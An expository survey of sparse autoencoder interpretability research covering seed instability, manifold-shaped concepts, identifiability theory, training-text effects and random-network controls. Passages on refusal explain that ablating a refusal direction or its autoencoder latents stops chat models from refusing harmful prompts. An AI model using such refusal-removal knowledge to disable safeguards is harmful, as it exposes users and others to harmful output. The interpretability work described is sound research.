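The reverse is true for an activation at 0 degrees. If the activations point evenly in all directions around the plane, both dictionaries have the same average loss, and which one training finds depends on the seed. But if the network has three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees that are usually active one at a time, the first dictionary needs fewer active latents, so training is more likely to find it. Instability of this kind therefore suggests that the activations aren't concentrated in particular directions strongly enough for the autoencoder to detect.

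Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such regions in GPT-2 by measuring how widely the unstable directions spread. They used effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. It was about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents, depending on the cutoff, and about 620 for the same number of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also approximated the unstable sets in other runs well. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one dictionary did almost as well on another.

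This is good evidence that instability is concentrated in the same part of activation space each time. It is weaker evidence for a region as clearly defined as the plane, since a random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of the squared length of an average direction. The region may also recur because GPT-2's activations vary little there, so training would barely favor one direction over another in any autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues suspected something like this and tried a loss that gives more weight to errors in low-variance directions. This reduced instability but made explained variance much worse.

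They tested the mechanism on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The latents for the other 20 matched the true features poorly and had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspace they occupied recurred clearly more than chance would predict.

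So a shared plane is enough to produce unstable latents. But the 20 features in that plane were real and each had a definite direction, even though the autoencoders couldn't separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these features by clustering what the reconstructions had missed, but their procedure relied on knowing how many features there were. An unstable latent in a language model could likewise come from a region where the network has distinct features that the method can't separate.

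Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. They also say that the exact shares depend on their cutoffs of 0.7 and 5%, and that they have shown how to gain stability without losing accuracy only for dictionaries built from several earlier runs.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week or the temperature. The days formed a loop, with neighboring days next to each other. Temperatures, ages and colors also formed smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds.

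They replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of positions on such shapes:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is a position on the shape for concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that shape in activation space. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues treat the formula as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it. They do have evidence that the shapes affect the network's output, which changed smoothly when they moved an activation gradually from the center of "Wednesday" to the center of "Thursday".

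An autoencoder could represent a curve in two ways. A small group of latents could span the space the curve lies in, all active together, with values that change along the curve. Or each latent could cover one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on Llama and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents for each shape, far more than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents were active for years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

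Latents can tile a curve in many ways. One run might have a latent that covers temperatures from 10 to 20 degrees, and another might have one that covers 15 to 25. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why dictionaries change with the seed, and that the different dictionaries may be equally valid. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the curve would be the phenomenon, and the boundaries between latents would be a peculiarity of the data. Days of the week may be an easier case than temperature, because their activations form seven clusters that most runs could find.

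If this is right, comparing latents by cosine similarity can miss what the runs have in common. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents belonging to one curve often don't have similar directions. They instead grouped latents by activity, estimating how strongly each pair tends to activate together or exclude each other, controlling for the rest of the dictionary. This grouping recovered the known shapes for temperature and color, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

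The account fits numbers and dates well. It is less clear whether it explains most of the instability in GPT-2, where many unstable latents respond to word fragments like "Tor", which have no obvious order along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues also infer the effect of the seed from the geometry. A direct test would retrain the autoencoder with a new seed and check whether the same curves recur with different tiles.

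### Whether matching latents do the same thing

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbors tend to recur more across seeds. They had expected such latents to recur least, as one might if freedom to rotate within a region causes instability. They trained TopK autoencoders from three seeds on the small model Pythia 70M and measured each latent's crowding as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. If one picks a stable and an unstable latent at random, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time.

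Crowded latents might only appear to recur, because a latent with many neighbors is more likely to have a match in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activity across tokens. The median correlation between a stable latent and its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matches were therefore genuine, at least in what the latents respond to. This shows that a crowded region can still produce the same latents each time, but it doesn't refute the shared-subspace explanation, which is about the latents that fail to recur.

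Two latents that respond to the same inputs may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the latent's one-to-one match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

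Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among the latents, so the successes weren't luck. The low figures are partly due to the matching method, which gives every latent a partner even when no good one exists.

Li's results also bear on the usual threshold. At the edited layer itself, the same measure of error for two latents is

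$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their values across all the inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of the sizes of those values. Suppose the two latents are always active together in perfect proportion, so that $\rho = 1$. The error is smallest when $r = c$, and is then $1 - c^2$. With $c = 0.7$ this is 0.51, twice what Li allows. To get down to 0.25, the cosine has to be at least 0.87. When Li fitted a rule for predicting which pairs would pass, the required cosine between decoder directions came out at 0.96.

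A latent that recurs at the 0.7 threshold may therefore recur only as a rough direction, and its versions may affect the network in noticeably different ways. Li worked with image models and a different autoencoder design, so the exact figures may not hold for GPT-2, but the arithmetic at the edited layer applies to any decoder directions.

### The case for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should make agreement between runs a standard test of an autoencoder. If latents change from run to run, other laboratories can't replicate a finding about them, and researchers have to name them again each time. Researchers who steer a model by turning up a latent, or who try to delete knowledge by removing one, also assume that the latent is well defined.

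Song and colleagues answer the objection that a decomposition only has to be useful by arguing that stable parts make it more useful. They also argue that people who would rather study larger circuits than single latents still need stability, because nobody can check a circuit whose parts differ in the next run. They accept that exploratory work can do without stability, and ask for it mainly where researchers make claims about causes or safety.

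Song and colleagues also think the pessimism has gone too far. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M, the average was about 0.80. It ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent, and latents with similar directions usually had similar descriptions. This conflicts less than it seems to with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. Song and colleagues also tried various settings for each design and kept those that gave the most agreement.

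The studies do disagree about which design is the most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK was more consistent than the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 include these:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
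| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

One possible reason is that the L1 dictionaries of Song and colleagues contained many rarely active latents, which pulled down the average. It isn't clear which result is more typical until someone runs both designs with the same settings and measure.

### A biased instrument repeats itself

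In the GPT-2 results, the L1 penalty gives more stable dictionaries but a worse reconstruction. Stability alone doesn't show that features belong to the network, since an autoencoder that ignored the network and always returned the same fixed list of directions would be perfectly stable. The L1 penalty encourages merging and absorption whatever the seed, so part of the stability of L1 dictionaries could also be a shared bias, just as an impure sample of lead biases every reading taken from it.

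Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show how allowing too few active latents can push every run toward the same error. They made artificial activations from five features, with an average of two on at a time, and one feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder allowed an average of two active latents found all five features. They then started another at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the direction of the feature that tended to occur with them.

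An incorrect dictionary can have a lower loss than the correct one when the autoencoder can use too few latents. In one example, about 11 of 50 features were on at a time, but the autoencoder could use only five latents at once. The dictionary it learned had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it "regardless of initialization". Which features get mixed depends on which ones occur together in the data. Since every seed uses the same data, we should expect different runs to make similar mistakes.

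They believe that most autoencoders in use allow too few active latents. This makes the TopK rows of the table hard to interpret. Lowering the limit from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62%. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, 64% of latents were stable at a limit of 64, but 3% were at a limit of 256. A researcher who chose the limit that gave the most stable latents would therefore choose a low one, and the latents may be most mixed at low limits.

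Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest instead using the average absolute cosine between latents within one dictionary, which should be lowest at the right limit because latents that mix the same features have more similar directions. In their artificial data, the average was lowest at the right limit. For Gemma 2 2B, single latents recognized labeled concepts best at the limit this method picked. This is a valuable check because the labeled concepts don't come from the autoencoder.

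Agreement between runs can also understate how well the dictionaries match the true features. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data made from 80 features. The dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with each other, because the spare latents meant that runs could learn different near-copies of the same features. In their other artificial tests the two measures rose and fell together, and they treat agreement between runs as a practical substitute for agreement with the truth. That seems reasonable as long as the settings suit the data, but with a language model, whether they do is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

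Stable latents depend partly on what the network has learned, since most of them disappear when Gerasimov and colleagues repeat the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. But they could still be a distorted version of what the network represents.

### Recovery in principle and in practice

Theorists study the conditions under which every run has to reach the same answer. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if any two runs with unlimited data satisfy

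$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z, \qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

for small errors $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$. The sparse codes of the two runs are $f$ and $f'$, their dictionaries are $D$ and $D'$, and $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition doesn't mention the network's true features, so researchers can test it on a real model.

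It requires the codes to agree as well as the dictionaries, because matching dictionaries don't guarantee matching codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while using different latents on the same input. When they trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active on an input in either run were active in both.

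They also prove that two runs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the data well, if the data contain varied enough combinations of latents, and if the dictionary roughly preserves lengths:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

This must hold for every code $z$ that uses only latents active on at least one of two inputs. The condition keeps these latents from pointing in nearly the same direction, which would make it hard to tell which one was responsible for an activation.

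*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that perfectly recovering the true features is among the best solutions when they are so rare that almost no input contains two of them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable when each input contains a limited number of them and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Like Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, these results apply only if activations are built from sparse features in the way they assume.

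Song and colleagues use an older theorem to argue that TopK autoencoders can be consistent. It says that two dictionaries of size $d$ must be the same, apart from order and scale, if each reconstructs a suitable set of

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

activations perfectly with $k$ active latents, and if different sparse codes always give different activations. In the small example they tested, with 16 latents and three active, $n$ is about 940,000. For the main GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents and 64 active, it is more than $10^{360}$. Far fewer activations may be enough in practice, since the theorem only says how many are sufficient. But those dictionaries also leave about 11% of the variance unexplained, and the theorem allows no error at all.

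Nelson and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder to meet the conditions of their theorem. They let latents take negative values, penalized dictionaries that distort lengths, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, the runs agreed almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.999. On Pythia 160M, the design reconstructed activations better than any other they tried, but its runs agreed slightly less than those of the ordinary TopK design, with an average cosine of 0.80 and about 38% of active latents in common. Runs of a simpler version, whose only change was to allow negative values, agreed more, with an average cosine of 0.87 and 63% of active latents in common.

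They suspect that training from different seeds gets stuck in different places. The artificial data were also built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and Pythia's activations may not have that structure. If some of Pythia's concepts lie on curves, a better encoder could follow the curves more closely and still cover them with different features in each run.

Training can also fail when the data fit the method's assumptions exactly. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, made activations from 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most about eight features active at a time, and trained 200 autoencoders of the original L1 design. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full set of features. A typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and the codes were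 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Plascencia tried doubling the training in one setting, and it made no difference. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure didn't recover the features either, though a third of them had too few latents to succeed.

Every seed ended in this state, with final losses that agreed to three decimal places. Plascencia doesn't report whether the runs found the same wrong directions, so these may not be stable latents in the sense of Gerasimov and colleagues. The runs' agreement on reconstruction didn't show whether they had found the features. Eight active features in 64 dimensions is a demanding test, and designs that revive dead latents might do better. Still, if autoencoders can miss features that are certainly there, disagreement between runs on a language model is weak evidence that the model has no features.

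Nelson and colleagues write that if two autoencoders uncover two different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be correct. This is right if each dictionary is taken as a list of the units that the network itself uses. But two dictionaries that divide the same loop of weekdays at different points could both describe the loop accurately, and it would be a mistake to attribute either set of borders to the network.

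## The text on which the autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder learns about a network only from the activations that some chosen text produces. Training lowers the average loss over that text,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}(x(t))\right]$$

where $t$ is a token in its context, $x(t)$ is the activation it produces, and $D$ is the collection of text. If researchers change $D$ and leave the network alone, the best dictionary will usually change too.

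Suppose a dictionary has room for one more latent. A latent for harmful requests would lower the loss by 2 whenever it was active, and a latent for line breaks in chemistry papers would lower it by 1. If harmful requests make up one token in 100,000 of some web text and the line breaks one in 10,000, the average reductions are 0.00002 and 0.0001, so training favors the line breaks. In a collection of chatbot conversations, the frequencies might instead be one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The average reductions would then be 0.002 and 0.00001, so training would favor harmful requests. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle also implies that the choice of text affects which features are learned, because a feature's frequency depends on both the text and the network.

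A dictionary can therefore lack latents for things the network has clearly learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in its 34-million-latent dictionary.

### Web text and the refusal direction

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Andy Arditi and others found that a single direction largely controls this behavior. They computed it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

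$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing this direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers find $r$ without using an autoencoder, so they can use it to check one.

In 2024, Connor Kissane and three colleagues did this for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large public collection made up mostly of web pages, papers, books and code, and the other used a million conversations between people and chatbots. Each dictionary was better on its own kind of text:

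| Training text | Test text | Average active latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81% |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75% |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 74% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 81% |

The gap was much larger for refusal. Kissane and colleagues ranked the latents by how much their average values differed between harmful and harmless instructions, then rebuilt $r$ from the highest-ranked ones. One latent from the conversation dictionary reconstructed $r$ better than 32 from the Pile dictionary. The most refusal-related latent in the conversation dictionary was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. Its nearest equivalent in the Pile dictionary was often active on harmful words, such as "bomb". Removing the conversation latent's direction also stopped more refusals than removing the Pile latent's, and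 slightly more than removing $r$.

They then trained two more autoencoders on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat tuning. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the autoencoder trained on the chat model with text from the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more here than the choice of network.

This seems to count against the idea that a dictionary describes its network. But the two networks are closely related, and the base model may already have had much of what the chat model uses to refuse. Kissane and colleagues also trained only one autoencoder for each combination of network and text, so the seed could explain part of the difference, though probably not the whole gap between one latent and 32.

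### How much dictionaries from different texts have in common

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares 73 autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and gives a rough idea of how much the training text matters. With 12,288 latents, two autoencoders trained on the same text with different seeds shared about 55% of their latents. One trained on the Pile and one trained on RedPajama, another broad collection, shared only 29%. For RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model, the overlap was 6%.

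The Pile and RedPajama runs shared a seed, which tends to make dictionaries look more alike, so these figures may understate the effect of the text. The TinyStories result is less surprising because children's stories contain no legal citations or computer code, which leaves thousands of latents free for finer distinctions among stories.

The amount of text matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on less text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token run, but only 2% of latents matched a latent in that run at a cosine of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. For the ReLU design, the share rose from 28% to 47%. These figures may be too high because the runs may have started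 from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs given as examples in the paper, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

They also tried selecting activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random. In the smallest sample, the selected activations were on average 29% longer than those from the full text. The resulting dictionaries usually reconstructed activations less well, but their latents were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons. So latents can become more interpretable because the sample is less typical of the network's activity.

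One possible reason for unstable latents is that the training text is unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, had language models write their own training text, starting from nothing but the marker that begins a document. They trained TopK autoencoders from two seeds on about 100 million tokens of it, and did the same with three collections of instructions and answers. The models in this test were two sizes of Pythia that nobody had tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the share of latents that matched across seeds at a cosine of 0.7:

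| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

When the researchers trained each Pythia model's autoencoders on text generated by the other model, agreement fell to 69% for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. This fits their explanation, though a gap of two or three points is weak evidence with only two seeds.

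A model's own writing had no such advantage over web text. In all five models that Cho and colleagues tried, at least one of two web collections gave more agreement than the model's own writing. For Llama 3.2 3B, agreement was 22% with both web collections and 18% with its own text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models can do, and that the generated text was too narrow. For example, Gemma 2B began its documents with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary. Very unfamiliar text therefore seems to make dictionaries less stable, but a model's own writing isn't a neutral sample of everything it represents, because the model writes it without a prompt and people mostly use models with prompts.

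Autoencoders trained on a model's own text did have other advantages. Classifiers using them did best in 12 of 18 comparisons, and in five of seven models these autoencoders had fewer "fake features", which Cho and colleagues define as latents active on more than a tenth of randomly generated token sequences. Such latents are not necessarily fake, because a network has activations for random tokens too, and a latent that responds to them might reflect something the network does represent, such as a token's position or how unpredictable the text is.

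### Finding a latent on one dataset and using it on another

Text can also mislead researchers after training, when they search a dictionary for a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for a chat version of Gemma 2. They picked the latents that best separated 1,000 answerable questions about short passages from 1,000 unanswerable ones, and trained linear probes on the same questions.

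On new questions of the same kind, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The researchers then tried four other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on equations that might contain an undefined variable. On questions asking the ages of people who might or might not be celebrities, a few latents did fairly well and the probe did badly. The latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Outside the original dataset, combining up to five latents did no better than using the best single one.

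When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found latents that were more than 80% accurate on it, but often not the ones the first search had picked. So the dictionary contained useful latents that the usual search missed. It is less clear whether the dictionary contained a latent for answerability. Noticing that a variable is undefined and failing to recognize a name may be different processes in the network, even though we call both kinds of question unanswerable. The probes don't settle this either, since their accuracy on other datasets varied a lot with the sample of questions used to train them.

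The training text may partly explain why sparse-autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used both to detect harmful intent in prompts. They had trained Gemma Scope's chat-model dictionaries on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without the chat model's replies. The test included prompts with new tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Linear probes were almost perfect. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Sets of about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the new tricks. Further training the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

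### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that a dictionary trained on a base model is still useful after chat tuning, even though tuning changes the network itself, because it mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, and applied them to the chat versions.

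Switching the base models from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base to the chat models then added another 2% to 3%. As in the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, changing the text made more difference than changing the network. For the Qwen dictionaries, unexplained variance rose very little in either step, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

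A base dictionary might work on a chat model simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues gave both models identical text and kept only the tokens, roughly 13% to 17% of the total, on which their activations had a cosine below 0.9. They then calculated

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

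averaging the errors over tokens. A ratio below 1 means that the base dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7. They also divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. Since 100 latents were active at a time, the two models had only about 18 to 67 of them in common on these tokens.

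This is good evidence that the old dictionary captures some of what changed, but weaker evidence that chat tuning adds no features, because a large dictionary can approximate a new direction by combining old ones. The low overlap may also be partly due to the TopK design, in which a small change in an activation can replace latents that were barely among the top 100.

In a test on refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they chose the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful instructions. The best combination of these had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Yet removing this combination cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the full direction did. Adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts about half the time. Latents chosen by their activity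 in the base model worked much less well, and the two sets shared only five latents.

The base dictionary therefore contains directions that matter for refusal in the chat model. But the results would look much the same if tuning had created a new refusal direction that overlaps with several old ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that how well dictionaries carry over depends on the model and the fine-tuning process.

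### The comparison with pressure

Dictionaries vary so much with their training text that, by Bogen and Woodward's test, we have reason to suspect an artifact. On this reading, a latent that appears when the autoencoder is trained on conversations, but not when it is trained on web text, belongs to the method.

The other reading is that a dictionary describes a network over a certain range of inputs, much as a melting point describes a substance at a certain pressure. Lead melts at about 327.5 °C at normal atmospheric pressure and roughly 8 degrees higher at a thousand atmospheres. Both results are facts about lead rather than artifacts of the pressure, but each has to be reported with the pressure at which it was measured.

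Some measures of similarity already depend on the range of inputs by definition. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity of two latents as

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}_D[h_k^2]}}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the latents' values and the averages are over a stated collection of inputs $D$. Suppose that two latents are active at strength 1 on the same 1% of conversation tokens and nowhere else in the conversations. Their similarity is 1. In web text, the second latent is also active on another 3% of tokens, and the similarity falls to $0.01/\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.04} = 0.5$. The latents haven't changed, so whether they count as the same feature has no answer until someone specifies the text. Theory has a similar limit. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training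 on less data eventually gives the same dictionary, but only if both runs sample from the same distribution and meet several other conditions, including identifiability.

The comparison with pressure works well for the text on which researchers use a dictionary, because that text changes the network's state, much as pressure changes the lead. It works less well for the training text, because changing that text also changes the autoencoder, which is more like recalibrating the thermometer. Kissane and colleagues applied both of their dictionaries to the same chat model on the same instructions, so the network's activations were identical. One dictionary still reconstructed the refusal direction much better, so the difference came from the dictionaries. Dorrell's tests on unfamiliar text show a related effect, in which a dictionary that suits English web text produces nested latents on French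 or Python.

Physicists can also calculate how lead's melting point changes with pressure from the heat it absorbs and how much it expands when it melts. There is no comparable rule for how a dictionary changes with its training text. The recovery principle is a start, since it favors common features. Consistent with it, Bricken and others at Anthropic reported getting more latents for biological weapons when they added text on the subject. A stricter test would be to train a series of dictionaries on mixtures ranging from all web text to all conversations. If a refusal latent appeared at some point and then kept the same direction and borders, the text would mainly have determined whether the method could detect it. If its borders moved with every change in the mixture, we would have little reason to attribute any particular borders to the network.

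The second reading is therefore more convincing about which features a dictionary includes than about how it separates them. A dictionary with no latent for refusal is merely incomplete, like a survey that left out one region of a country. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoders mixed features according to which ones occurred together, and specifying the training text would not make the mixed latents correct.

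### Missed features and invented ones

The evidence that a dictionary has missed a feature is strongest when a method without an autoencoder finds the feature's direction, the network's behavior depends on that direction, and training the autoencoder on better-chosen text produces a latent for it. Refusal in Qwen meets all three conditions.

Harmful intent in Gemma is less clear. Probes can detect it, but a probe trained only on the autoencoder's reconstructions does worse on new kinds of prompts than one trained on the activations, so the autoencoder is losing relevant information. Smith and colleagues point out, however, that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, and the probe could be combining many others. The half of the gap that chat data closed was probably due to missing or poorly learned latents. The remaining half could be due to the same problem or to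 the lack of a single concept for the autoencoder to find.

The problem may also be the encoder, if it fails to activate a direction that the dictionary contains when inputs are unfamiliar. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a way to distinguish encoder problems from dictionary problems by keeping the dictionary fixed and replacing the encoder with a search for the best sparse code for each input. If the search recovers the concept, the problem was the encoder. Otherwise, the problem may be the dictionary, or the network may lack the concept.

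To show that a method has invented a feature, researchers need inputs that separate things that occur together in the autoencoder's training text. Suppose that every recipe in that text comes from one website and ends with the same legal notice, and that the dictionary has a single latent for recipes with that notice. Training more autoencoders with different seeds won't help, because they all use the same text. Researchers could instead give the network recipes without the notice and notices without recipes. If the activations for the two vary independently, the network represents them separately and the combined latent came from the autoencoder's training text. But the network may have learned from the same website. If recipes alone also produce the part of the activation that normally goes with the notice, the network has joined the two, and the combined latent may be accurate.

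## Random networks and interventions as tests

Robert Wood discredited N-rays by secretly removing the prism, which made no difference to what the observers reported. Retraining an autoencoder with another seed, size or text is a weaker test, because each run still uses the trained network. The equivalent of removing the prism is to run the method on a random network, which has learned nothing. Researchers can also intervene on a trained network by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from a latent's label.

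### Labels for random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared five trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but left the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, unchanged. A third used the model's weights from before training. For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 32 latents active at a time.

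Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each dictionary. To score a description, the same model read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For Pythia 6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. The scores fell to about chance only in this control.

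The paper shows 16 randomly chosen latents for most versions of Pythia 6.9B, two from every fourth layer. The table gives their averages. "Spread" measures how widely a latent's strongest activity is distributed over different tokens. A spread of 0 means that all of this activity is on a single token.

| Version | Label score | Spread, layers 0–8 | Spread, layers 12–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
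| Random weights, original embeddings | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Sixteen latents are a small sample, but they show why the label scores are so similar. In the random networks, most latents respond to only one or two tokens, so they are easy to describe. One that responds to "vegetables" scores 0.96. In the trained network, latents from later layers respond to a wider range of tokens and are harder to describe. The two trained examples from layer 28 score 0.71 and 0.63. Two from the same layer with random weights and the original embeddings score 0.90 and 1.00, the latter for a latent that responds to the ampersand.

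A high score doesn't guarantee a sensible description. One latent from a random network scores 0.95 with the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", although the passages shown with it share only the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The judging model may have relied on the repeated marking of the same letters instead of the description.

Heap and colleagues also found that measures of reconstruction often failed to separate trained from random networks. More training text and different dictionary sizes made little difference in the cases they tested. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Some latents in the trained network respond to many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions, and the random networks had no such latents.

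A random network can produce tidy latents because it still receives real text. Suppose that the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code that records which words or properties are present and $D$ holds their directions. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the code $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Real layers also have nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with such a step, the output still looked sparse. Input with no sparse structure also looked sparser after passing through the network, so random networks may add some apparent structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparse structure or adding it matters more in language models.

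The random network's activations carry information about the word "vegetables", and the latent tracks it, so the latent is not an artifact in the way that N-rays were. But it would be a mistake to infer from the latent's label that the network had learned anything about vegetables.

### The dead salmon

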